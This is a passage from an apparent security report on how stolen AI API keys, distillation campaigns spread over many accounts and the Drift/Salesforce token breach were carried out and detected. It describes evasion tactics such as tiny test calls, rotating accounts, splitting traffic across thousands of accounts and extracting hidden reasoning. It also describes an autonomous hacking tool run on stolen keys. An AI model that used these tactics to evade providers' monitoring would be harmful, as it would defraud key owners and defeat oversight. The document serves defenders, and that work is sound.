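The next step is usually a tiny test call. One group in Mandiant's report collected corporate AI keys from public code on GitHub and checked each with a request for a single token of output. David reports that the victims' detection tools missed these checks. A spending alarm could hardly have caught them, since each one costs a fraction of a cent. An alarm for an account's first call to a model would go off however small the call was, but it has to cover every way of calling a model. McCloskey found some tools using InvokeModel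 and others using Converse, both AWS calls that run models, and advises monitoring both.

Heavy use comes last. In CrowdStrike's case, the requests varied in length and went to several models in several regions. Many seemed to come from the intruder's own customers. The intruder also ran small checks to see whether the service was still available. A company's own application tends to be more regular, using one or two models and prompts built from the same template. A sudden mixture of models and request lengths can reveal a reseller even when total usage isn't unusual.

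### What is lost without the prompts

All of these traces can appear in an audit log that contains none of the text sent to the model. On AWS, that text goes into the separate, optional content log. Red Canary describes visibility on Azure as very limited unless the customer routes requests through an additional Microsoft gateway. Google Cloud always records administrative activity, but customers have to enable the more detailed data-level events and may have to pay for the extra volume.

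A victim with only the audit record can usually identify the stolen credential and the models the thief ran with it, but not what the thief asked for. For example, Duggan recommends searching for test requests that limit the reply to one token, but on AWS an analyst needs the content log or separate token counts to tell these from real requests.

The content of prompts and replies may matter much more after the theft. Pogorelec describes an autonomous hacking tool on sale in a restricted criminal forum. The buyer pastes in stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models, sets a budget and gives the tool a list of targets. The owners of the keys then pay for attacks on other people's systems. If a target later asks a key's owner what happened, an audit log can confirm that somebody ran a model at the time of the attack, but not whether the model was used to plan it.

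Recording prompts carries risks beyond privacy and cost. Red Canary warns that analysts who review a hijacked account may come across disturbing material. A content log can also be valuable to intruders, because developers sometimes paste passwords into prompts. Mandiant found intruders searching code, databases and access logs for more credentials. A company can reduce these risks by keeping the content log in a separate account, limiting who can read it, and deleting entries after a short period.

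In Sysdig's first cases in 2024, some thieves checked whether the victim was recording prompts. The check left an entry in the audit log. Ordinary applications rarely need to make this check, so it is a good basis for an alarm.

### Storm-2139: from forbidden images to the sellers

Microsoft's case against a resale network, which it named Storm-2139, also began with the content being generated. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using API keys for Azure OpenAI, its hosted version of OpenAI's models, to generate material that broke its rules. Its investigators then found that the keys had come from paying customers who didn't know about the misuse.

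According to Microsoft's court filings, the network built a program called de3u that used the stolen keys to generate images. A relay passed users' requests to Azure. Microsoft divided the people involved into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, and users who made the images. Many of the images were sexual pictures of celebrities and others who had not consented.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued in federal court in Virginia and obtained an order to seize a website central to the operation. The seizure also helped the investigation, because members of the network began guessing at one another's identities in chat channels, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. These were allegations in a civil case, and Microsoft said it was also preparing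 criminal referrals.

A single customer would have struggled to trace the network. It could have noticed unfamiliar calls on its own key and cancelled it, but the relay would have switched to another customer's key. Microsoft was able to compare stolen keys from several customers and trace them to the same tools and to the sellers. But it could not determine exactly how the thieves had obtained all the keys, so some customers may never have learned what they needed to fix.

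### Minutes of theft, hours of billing delay

The intruder in CrowdStrike's report sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second, before throttling, the enforcement of a rate limit, held back the rest. The Jet Night calls averaged at least 17 a second over eight hours. CrowdStrike's report gives no final bill, and the request count is a poor guide to the cost because some requests may have failed.

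Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* describes an even shorter burst, in an intrusion run by AI software. The calls came about 2.5 milliseconds apart, far too fast for a person. Such speed is a useful sign of misuse when the credential belongs to someone who normally clicks through a web console, but much less useful when it belongs to a program, because legitimate programs are just as fast.

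Billing alerts work on a different timescale. AWS has long documented its budget figures as updating up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and Microsoft has documented a check of Azure budgets every 24 hours. Token counts and spending caps can be much quicker. A thief who spends $100,000 a day gets through about $70 a minute, so the delay alone would cost the victim these amounts:

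| Control | Typical delay | Spent during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's token counts | 5 minutes | $350 |
| Google's caps on Gemini projects | 10 minutes | $700 |
| AWS budget alerts | 8 to 12 hours | $33,000 to $50,000 |
| Azure budget alerts | 24 hours | $100,000 |

The real losses would be higher for every control except the cap, because someone also has to read the alert and cancel the credential. All 500,000 Jet Night calls could have been made between two updates of an AWS budget. CrowdStrike's two-minute burst would have ended before the fastest of these figures arrived.

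A slow alert may still be useful. Elastic's intrusion involved eight identities in four AWS accounts and lasted 16 days. An alert that arrived half a day late would have missed the 141-millisecond burst, but it could have shortened the intrusion by more than two weeks.

### Limiting what a valid credential can do

Calls made with a stolen credential are hard to tell from the owner's because the credential is valid. The provider checks the key, finds that it has permission and runs the model. CrowdStrike notes that single calls can look legitimate and that malicious activity becomes visible in the speed, frequency and context of the calls taken together. Red Canary, which sells detection services, calls anomaly detection in the cloud "incredibly difficult in practice". The most dependable measures limit what a valid credential can do, so that fewer calls need judging.

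The defence is simplest for a company that uses no AI models, which can deny access to every model service and set an alarm for any attempt to use one. Red Canary recommends placing the denial at the highest level of the organisation, where it overrides any permission granted lower down. An intruder who takes over an ordinary account then can't run a model unless they also control the top-level account.

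A company that does use models can block all models, regions and roles except those it needs. This is less convenient because developers will want to try new models and someone has to approve each one, but it makes the alarm for refused calls much more informative. A refused call in a region where the company has never worked is probably either a mistake or a theft, and staff can usually tell which by asking one person.

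Quotas limit the damage when a call is allowed. Throttling restrained CrowdStrike's intruder within two minutes, without anyone having to notice. A company can improve on the provider's general limit by setting one close to its own needs. Suppose its assistant never sends more than 20 requests a minute and the company sets a limit of 60. A two-minute burst then gets 120 requests through instead of up to 200,000. But AWS counts many of its quotas separately for each model and region, so a thief with access to ten models in ten regions could send 12,000 in that time. Denying access to the unused models and regions brings the number back to 120.

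Some companies enforce quotas by sending all model requests through LiteLLM, a gateway program that issues its own limited keys. Duggan notes that Google's report lists a flaw in LiteLLM that intruders used to turn such keys into administrator keys. Companies that rely on a gateway to enforce limits need to patch it as promptly as anything else exposed to the internet.

Short-lived credentials, which METR also adopted, make a leak less useful to a thief but offer little protection if the thief can create new ones. The intruder CrowdStrike described used a long-lived key to get temporary credentials, and some of the intruders Mandiant described used stolen corporate logins to generate new keys. Permission to create credentials therefore needs closer control than the credentials themselves.

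As Sugue describes, one of the intruders in Mandiant's report kept creating and deleting service accounts, a method the report calls "burn and rotate", and watched the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing. No account lasted long enough to have a baseline of normal use, so the company would have to add up usage across the whole organisation or set an alarm for the creation of service accounts. Constantly creating and deleting accounts stands out in most companies, but not in those whose own software does the same.

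Decoy keys have no legitimate use, so the operator doesn't have to judge whether someone is using them legitimately. The operator leaves a real-looking credential where a thief would search and gets an alert as soon as anyone tries it. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an experiment in which two researchers placed such keys on a small network of decoy machines. Over six days, one attacker using six Google Cloud machines stole 53 of them. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took seventeen sets of credentials, and within ten seconds someone was trying them on the cheapest text-generating model that Amazon sells.

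The thief's software identified itself by dozens of different names, including those of well-known AI companies' web crawlers, so a rule based on the declared name would not have reliably caught it. On 3 September someone tried a stolen decoy key from a machine that had never contacted the decoy network. A list of the addresses seen during the thefts would have missed that attempt, but using the key still triggered an alert.

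Almost every alert from a decoy key is real, and few statistical alarms are that reliable when thefts are rare. But a decoy in a configuration file won't catch a thief who tricks an employee into pasting in an access token. It also gives very little warning if the genuine keys are in the same file, because the thief's software may test them within the same ten seconds. Operators can still use that time by having the alert automatically disable every credential stored beside the decoy. A false alert would interrupt their own service, but a decoy key should produce very few.

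## Anthropic and the 24,000 accounts: finding coordinated use

The thieves in the earlier cases left a spike in usage or an odd call on somebody's account. A customer with enough accounts can avoid both by giving each account a small share of the work. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 accounts in this way to copy Claude's abilities. To find such a campaign, a provider has to work out which accounts belong to the same customer.

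The accusation concerned distillation, in which a developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. This is usually legitimate, and AI companies distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when it is a covert, industrial-scale attempt to copy a model's capabilities without permission. Providers forbid this in their terms of service, but as *DistillGuard* (2026) points out, a provider can't distinguish an individual distillation query from a legitimate one.

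### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies reached it through proxy services that resell access, using accounts opened under false pretences.

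The prompts focused on coding, tool use and reasoning. Users of DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which gives a student model more to learn from than the answer alone. They also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trying things and being scored.

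Anthropic didn't publish when each campaign began or when its staff first noticed it, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

### Why limits on each account fail

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. One developer with a coding agent can make that many calls in a few days. The number per account also varied widely. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. At the other extreme, a single proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, the network replaced it.

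Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers later campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives enough figures to estimate the daily load on each account:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 860 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), reasoning extraction | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | about 280 |
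| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |

A limit of 200 exchanges a day would have slowed Alibaba and Zhipu, along with many honest programmers, and would have missed the other two. A limit low enough to stop Moonshot's accounts would make Claude useless to almost everyone.

Early research on this problem also looked at one client at a time. PRADA, which Mika Juuti and colleagues first published in 2018, measured how far each new query lay from the client's previous ones. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. The attacks known at the time used artificial queries, spaced to explore the model efficiently, and their distances did not fit the curve. PRADA raised an alarm when a client's distances departed far enough from it.

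Such a test needs many queries from the same client. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, gives a formula for how the evidence builds up on one account:

z ≈ ε × √v

Here v is the number of queries the account has sent and ε is the strength of the evidence in each query. Suppose ε is 0.1. An account with 670 queries scores about 2.6, below the usual threshold of three. If one account had sent all 16 million queries, it would score 400. An attacker could keep every account below three by spreading the queries evenly over about 17,800 accounts, fewer than the 24,000 Anthropic found.

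### Linking the accounts

The evidence is therefore still there, but the provider has to combine it across accounts. Anthropic has named the signals it uses but has not published its detectors. A provider can start by linking any two accounts that share a detail such as a payment card, network address or sign-up date. Accounts with many links form a candidate group. A shared card is strong evidence, but a shared network address is much weaker because a university or mobile network can put thousands of people behind one address.

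Timing can also link accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, which Anthropic interpreted as "load balancing", or dividing requests among accounts to get more through and avoid detection. Moonshot's accounts were harder to connect because they were of different types and reached Claude by several routes. Alibaba's later campaign used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Some operators also automatically remove identifying details from their requests, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*.

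Where those links are missing, similar prompts may still connect the accounts. Software can convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then look for clusters of similar prompts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Anybody might send this once, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest coordination. Alibaba made detection easier by adding the same fixed text to every request.

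The provider can then check what the group uses the model for. A group collecting training data tends to aim most of its requests at a few valuable capabilities, while a few hundred unrelated customers will ask for a wide mix, such as recipes, contracts, homework and code.

Finally, the provider can test whether accounts in the group change their behavior at the same time. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers also try a new model on its first day, so the provider needs to compare the group's switching rate with the normal rate. Suppose 10% of accounts normally switch that quickly. In a group of 200 unrelated accounts, about 20 would switch, with a standard deviation of about 4.2. If 100 switched, that would be 19 standard deviations above the average, far too many to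 attribute to chance.

But this only shows that the accounts are related. A company with 200 API keys can also move them all on the same morning by changing one line in its settings.

### Detectors that judge groups

Two papers by Snigdha Chandan Khilar, an independent researcher, test how well this approach can work. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) assumes that the attacker has hidden every shared card and address, leaving only the prompts. The detector summarises each account's topics and compares them with the previous four weeks of traffic. It then searches for accounts that differ from normal use in the same way, even if each differs only slightly. It raises an alarm if the most distinctive group stands out more than such groups did in past weeks.

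Khilar inserted invented campaigns of 50 accounts into real conversations with a public chatbot. Monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost none of them. Khilar then tested detectors that judged accounts as a group on 17 weeks of data not used to design them. They caught campaigns built from a public maths dataset in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. When half of each account's prompts were copied from real users as camouflage, the best detector still caught the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the test.

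These results are good, but the test conditions favored the detectors. The 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test, whereas 50 among 100,000 would be 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was sensitive without raising too many false alarms. An attacker could also start small and grow slowly, so that the campaign became part of the baseline. This tactic cut the best detector's catch rate from 98% to 32%.

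Ordinary users coordinate too. Students work on the same assignment, and companies send prompts from the same template. One of Khilar's detectors flagged an innocent team testing a model from three or ten accounts about 80% of the time, as often as it flagged distillation. Such an alarm can help a reviewer decide which accounts to check, but it shouldn't lead to an automatic ban.

Timing can be informative without any prompts at all. In the second paper, Khilar uses only the moments when each request arrives and its answer ends. Suppose eight programs share forty accounts. Each program sends a request, waits for the answer and then sends another from a different account. Whenever one account goes quiet, another soon becomes busy, so the total number of requests in progress hardly changes. Khilar measures this with a ratio:

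R = variance of the group's total activity / sum of the variances of each account's activity

For unrelated accounts, R is about 1. If the eight programs are each busy 80% of the time and choose accounts at random, R falls to about 0.2.

The method works best after another alarm has identified part of a campaign. In Khilar's content study, one detector flagged only 12% to 31% of the accounts involved, but 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged were involved. Given a fifth of a group's accounts, the timing method could rank the remaining accounts within 20 minutes. For several common ways of sharing accounts, it ranked a random group member above a random outsider 92% to 100% of the time.

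One of the groups the method ranked perfectly was an innocent company spreading its work over ten keys. Timing can show that accounts share software, but the provider needs other evidence to know why. The method also fails if the attacker assigns each program its own account, because the traffic then looks exactly like that of separate customers running batch jobs. Khilar also searched real production traffic for planted groups without any starting accounts, and that search failed.

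Relayed requests are perhaps the hardest for any detector to catch. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Real users wrote those prompts, so they looked like ordinary use. DeepSeek did much the same with selected customers who used outside coding tools.

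### Faster bans and less useful answers

After the February report, Anthropic moved away from banning proxy accounts one by one and now tries to trace them to an organisation first, so that it can act against the whole network. Alibaba's campaign shows why this is necessary and why it is difficult, because Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000. Anthropic also requires some suspicious customers to verify their identity.

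By October, Anthropic was often banning distillation accounts within two hours of their joining a campaign, according to figures that Khilar quotes. An account working at the peak rate of Alibaba's accounts could complete about 70 exchanges in that time, so collecting a million would take around 14,000 accounts and make the campaign much more expensive. Anthropic is unlikely to ban accounts as quickly in a relay like Moonshot's, whose accounts sent about one request every four hours.

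Anthropic puts the classifiers' false alarm rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to accounts, a million legitimate customers would produce fewer than 1,000 wrongful flags. Most alarms would be real, because there are 24,000 fraudulent accounts to find, compared with the single stolen key in the earlier example. Even so, Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic may charge customers for legitimate requests that it blocks.

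The accuracy of such a rate is hard to judge. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, simulated a provider's traffic, including campaigns spread over many accounts, and trained a detector on it. The detector scored 0.993 out of 1 against the true labels, which are known in a simulation, on a measure that combines the share of misuse caught with the share of alarms that are real. It scored only 0.313 against the labels that a real security team would have, because those labels miss much of the misuse and correct alarms can count as errors. Missed campaigns can also make a provider's record look better than it is.

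Other changes make Claude's answers less useful to a distiller. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and newer versions prevent new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the full reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, from early evidence, that its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this data is measured in reasoning tokens. Anthropic can only count extraction that it recognises, so distillers moving to methods it hasn't yet found could account for part of the fall.

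Providers could also subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, as the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommend in a joint advisory of September 2026. But *DistillGuard* tested nine versions of defences that act on a model's output and found that most gave little protection against even the simplest attacker. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers without knowing why.

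Diao and colleagues propose a gentler method in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). A model's answers vary partly at random, and a distiller with fifty accounts benefits from collecting many different answers to similar questions. The method links the random choices across accounts. Each customer still gets answers of normal quality and variety, but extra accounts give a distiller much less new training material. The provider doesn't have to decide which customers are distilling, which avoids most of the problems above.

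### How strong is the case against the companies?

Anthropic is both the accuser and the main source. Its February report contains no logs or account identifiers that an outsider could check. Anthropic also competes with the companies it named, and it used the report to argue for American export controls on advanced chips. The accusation may still be true, but some parts of it have better support than others.

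The best-supported claim is that many of the accounts worked together. A provider can readily see shared payments, synchronised traffic and repeated prompts in its logs, and innocent explanations for these patterns become less plausible at this scale.

Identifying the company behind the accounts takes more evidence than showing that they are coordinated. Anthropic cites network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, sightings by other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. That is strong evidence if the details are genuine. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product plans. The timing adds little by itself because AI companies release models often. Shared infrastructure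 can also point to the wrong company, because resellers serve several clients. Anthropic found that some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Reports from other American companies make Anthropic's general account more credible. Just Security says OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, with activity going back to the first week of July. Anthropic dates DeepSeek's extraction of Claude's reasoning to the same month. But these companies share Anthropic's commercial interest, and their reports don't verify its particular attributions.

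The agencies' September advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, five of which also appear in Anthropic's reports. Government agencies may have intelligence that companies lack, but the advisory is careless in places. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 came out in January. The printed dates therefore can't be right, though DeepSeek may have used the two models for later versions of V3.

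The advisory also infers from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) objects that the published figures don't measure how much Chinese AI depends on the practice. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to that dependence. In Khilar's experiments, a very small model that was bad at school maths gained 10.4 percentage points from 3,000 examples. A somewhat larger model that already had the skill gained 9.8 points from 100 examples, mostly by learning the expected answer format, and nothing more from 900.

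People also disagree about what counts as wrongdoing. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Some of the use Anthropic describes, such as Alibaba's engineers using Claude to help build internal software, is fairly ordinary apart from who was doing it. Secretly passing customers' conversations to a competitor is much harder to defend, and those customers may have the strongest complaint.

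### What the provider has to read and keep

Anthropic learned of the relays by examining the relayed material. It found names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of Xiaomi's users, working passwords for a Russian government database, and surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu that someone had uploaded thinking they were using Kimi. These people had not chosen to deal with Anthropic. Exposing the relays helped them, but it required a second company to look through their data.

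Some methods are less intrusive than others. Many business customers want a contract with zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store prompts and replies after answering. What remains possible depends on the contract's wording, but broadly:

| Method | What the provider needs | Without stored prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cards and addresses | Account and billing records | Still works |
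| Timing | Two times for each request | Still works if the contract allows usage metadata |
| Similar prompts | The text, or embeddings made from it | Works only if the provider can analyse prompts on arrival and keep the results |
| Searching old traffic for a newly found pattern | The original text | Impossible |

The last row matters because investigators often learn late what to look for. If an analyst discovers in July that a fixed phrase identifies a campaign, they could search stored prompts to find every account that has used it since May. Without stored prompts, the provider can only watch for the phrase from then on.

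Keeping embeddings instead of text is a partial compromise. Khilar's detector needs only numerical summaries of past weeks to set its baseline, so a provider could delete most of the text quickly. But an embedding can reveal much of what somebody wrote, and Khilar warns that pooling all users' queries can itself leak information. A reviewer also needs to see some prompts before deciding whether a flagged group is a distiller or a company running tests. The most defensible arrangement is probably to monitor everyone's metadata and store or open text only for groups already under suspicion, though the provider would lose whatever those groups sent before then.

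Some people use zero-retention contracts to hide their activity. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude and used a zero-retention service to conceal what they asked. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partner companies with zero-retention terms. A provider may verify such a partner's identity without knowing who the partner's customers are, and it then has to rely on the partner to keep and review an access log.

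## The Drift chat agent breach: bulk data exports through a trusted connection

Drift is an AI chat agent, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, that companies add to their websites to answer potential customers. It can connect to a company's account at Salesforce, a cloud service where many businesses keep records of customers, sales and support requests. An administrator approves the connection once, and Drift then holds an access token for those records.

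In August 2025, someone used stolen Drift tokens to copy records from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. The thief wanted data, rather than free use of models as in the METR and cloud cases, and didn't have to trick the chat agent to get it. Because the tokens were valid, a victim could recognise the theft only by where the requests came from, what data they read and how much.

### From Salesloft's code to 700 companies

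Salesloft hired Mandiant to investigate. According to Mandiant's findings in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intrusion began on 22 March 2025. Between March and June, the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code storage service, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then entered the Amazon cloud environment where Drift ran and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

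The thefts from Salesforce accounts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat intelligence group. The intruder searched the copied records for credentials, including long-lived AWS keys, which can also be used to run models at someone else's expense. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token on 20 August, 151 days after the intruder's first activity at Salesloft. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

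Salesloft at first said the breach did not affect customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. The software company Elastic (2025) received no notice that it was affected but investigated anyway. Its Salesforce records were safe, but it found one exposed email account.

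### Five days in Cloudflare's logs

Cloudflare, which runs a large network that speeds up and protects websites, used Drift to let visitors contact it. After the breach, Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of the intruder's actions, with times given to the second in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

The earliest trace of the attack was outside Salesforce, at 11:51 on 9 August, when someone used TruffleHog, a program that searches for leaked credentials, to check whether a Cloudflare customer's API token was valid. The check failed. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from, though it may have been in the records of an earlier Drift victim. One failed check means little at a company of Cloudflare's size, but three days later someone at the same network address logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen Drift credential.

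| Time in August (UTC) | Intruder's activity | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14:08 | Logged in and listed the types of record | 1 second |
| 13th, 19:33:02 | Looked up how support cases are structured, then read some | 9 seconds |
| 14th, 00:17:40 | Counted accounts, contacts and users; examined staff records and usage limits | 10 hours 52 minutes |
| 16th, 19:26:37 | Logged in and counted the support cases | 91 seconds |
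| 17th, 11:11:23 | Logged in from a new address and counted them again | 32 seconds |
| 17th, 11:11:56 | Exported the support cases in bulk | 3 minutes 22 seconds |
| 17th, 11:15:42 | Deleted the export job | Immediate |

Before 17 August, the intruder was mostly exploring. A query that counts records returns a single number, however many there are, so it would be unlikely to trigger an alarm based on the amount of data read. Cloudflare believes the intruder checked the usage limits to stay within them and avoid detection.

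The session on 13 August was more serious. It ended with a broad query of the support cases, which returned one of the larger early responses, and Cloudflare counts this as theft of customer data. An alarm triggered only by the bulk export would therefore have gone off almost four days after the first loss.

The export used a Salesforce function for copying large numbers of records. It took the text of the support cases but no attachments. The intruder deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished, which removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. According to Salesforce's *Bulk API 2.0 Event Type*, the system logs an event when a bulk job is created, finishes or is deleted. Deleting a job therefore creates another log entry, and deleting an export within seconds is suspicious in itself.

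### A delay of almost 11 days

Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it, between 10 and 11 days after the first login and about six days after the export. The stolen tokens had stopped working three days before the notification.

Salesloft had published a notice on 20 August and asked Drift's administrators to reconnect to Salesforce. At the time, Cloudflare had no indication that its data was affected. When a trusted connection needs a new approval, that is a good reason to ask the supplier why and to check the log. Doing so on 20 August could have shortened the delay by three days, although the attacker already had the data.

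Customers sometimes paste passwords or access tokens into support requests, so Cloudflare wrote software to search the stolen support cases for its own credentials. It found 104 API tokens, replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Customers who had pasted in passwords for other companies' services had to change those themselves, and most would have had no reason to do so until Cloudflare notified them on 2 September, 16 days after the export.

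### What is normal for a connected service

A program's behaviour is usually easier to predict than a person's. Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis* describes steady, round-the-clock activity from the accounts that connected services use. These accounts also tend to connect from a fixed set of addresses. Drift's addresses were public, and Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that customers could get the list before the attack.

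Cloudflare has not published Drift's normal pattern of use. Apart from the addresses, the middle column of this table is therefore a guess at what a sales chat agent would do:

| Part of the baseline | Likely normal use | First departure |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Drift's published list | 12 August, first login |
| Order of calls | The same few reads and writes, repeated | 12 August, one second later |
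| Types of record | Contacts and sales leads | 13 August, support cases |
| Rows read per day | Tens or hundreds | Perhaps 13 August, certainly 17 August |
| Bulk-export function | Never used | 17 August, as the export began |

The baseline should also include the client software. Cloudflare lists several names that the intruder's programs sent, including "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which would look odd coming from a chat agent. Cloudflare does not say when each name first appeared, and a thief can fake these names, as in the decoy-key experiment.

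The IP address a request came from was the best early sign of the breach. Clari/Salesloft advises customers to treat any successful use of a Drift token from an unlisted address as suspect. Stefaniak, in *Why Salesforce API Breaches Often Go Undetected Despite 'Normal' Usage*, suggests waiting for a minimum amount of activity before raising an alert, because a single request from a new address may be noise while 50 from a new country deserve attention. That works well for employees who travel, but a service with fixed addresses should trigger an alert on the first request from an unlisted one, because Cloudflare's timeline lists fewer than 20 requests before the export.

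The operator also has to check the exact address. Of the 20 malicious addresses that Google published, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Cloudflare's intruder used the other two, which belonged to ordinary cloud companies, so blocking Tor would not have stopped this theft. One of the two was at Amazon, where Drift itself ran, so an operator whose baseline recorded only the network's owner could have accepted it as normal.

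Row counts give a much stronger signal, but only after the user has read the data. In Salesforce's worked example, an invented employee normally reads 99 rows a day, with a standard deviation of about 36. On the day she starts collecting data for her next employer, she reads 4,151 rows, which gives a z-score of 111. Stefaniak adds that a thief can stay within the usual volume by reading different records, which row counts would not detect.

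Even a log that arrives a day late can help catch the early signs of a breach. Salesforce's free log files cover the previous day and, as Stefaniak explains, remain available for only 24 hours. If Cloudflare had relied on these files, an automatic address check on 13 August could have flagged the first login about four days before the export. The export would not have appeared in the files until 18 August, when only investigators could use the record.

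### Stopping an export that takes three minutes

The export began shortly after eleven on a Sunday morning and took just over three minutes, so an alarm read an hour after it started would have come too late to stop it. Salesforce warns that its anomaly alerts for API use can take hours, because the system first has to collect the logs and compare them with each account's history, and that the alerts do not block anything. It recommends fixed rules for stopping known risky behaviour as it happens.

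According to Salesforce's *Get Started with Transaction Security*, such a rule can block an operation, require a second login factor or send a notification. A second factor is a good compromise for an employee, who can confirm the request and continue. A connected service has nobody to confirm the request, so the rule must either allow the operation or block it.

If the job copied a million support cases at an even rate, about 5,000 a second, a limit of 10,000 rows would stop it after two seconds. Salesforce introduced a default rule in 2026 that requires an extra identity check when someone exports more than 10,000 records, but it covers exports from the user interface, and the Drift attacker used the API. A row limit also has to apply to a connection's daily total, since otherwise a thief can split one large export into many small ones.

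Restricting which addresses can use a connection stops the theft earlier still. Okta, which sells login and identity software, also used Drift. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone tried a stolen Drift token on the company's Salesforce account, but Salesforce refused the attempt because it came from an unauthorised address. Okta found the failed attempts only when it searched its logs after hearing about the breach.

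This protection took a lot of work because Okta applied the restriction to its employees too, and so had to route all their connections through a private network with known addresses. Many cloud services don't offer address restrictions. A service without them may be able to bind each token to the program that requested it, using a cryptographic key that stays on that program's machine. A thief who copies only the token then can't use it elsewhere.

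Salesforce also has a narrower control for refresh tokens, the longer-lived credentials that a service exchanges for new access tokens. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* explains that this control rejects any exchange from outside the service's declared addresses. A thief who already has a working access token may still be able to use it until it expires.

Cloudflare's main response was to disconnect every outside service from Salesforce and reconnect them one by one with new credentials, which it now replaces weekly. If it had already been replacing credentials weekly, and the timing was random, there would have been about a 65% chance of a replacement in the 109 hours between the first login and the export. But, as at METR, a thief who was still inside the system could have copied the new credentials.

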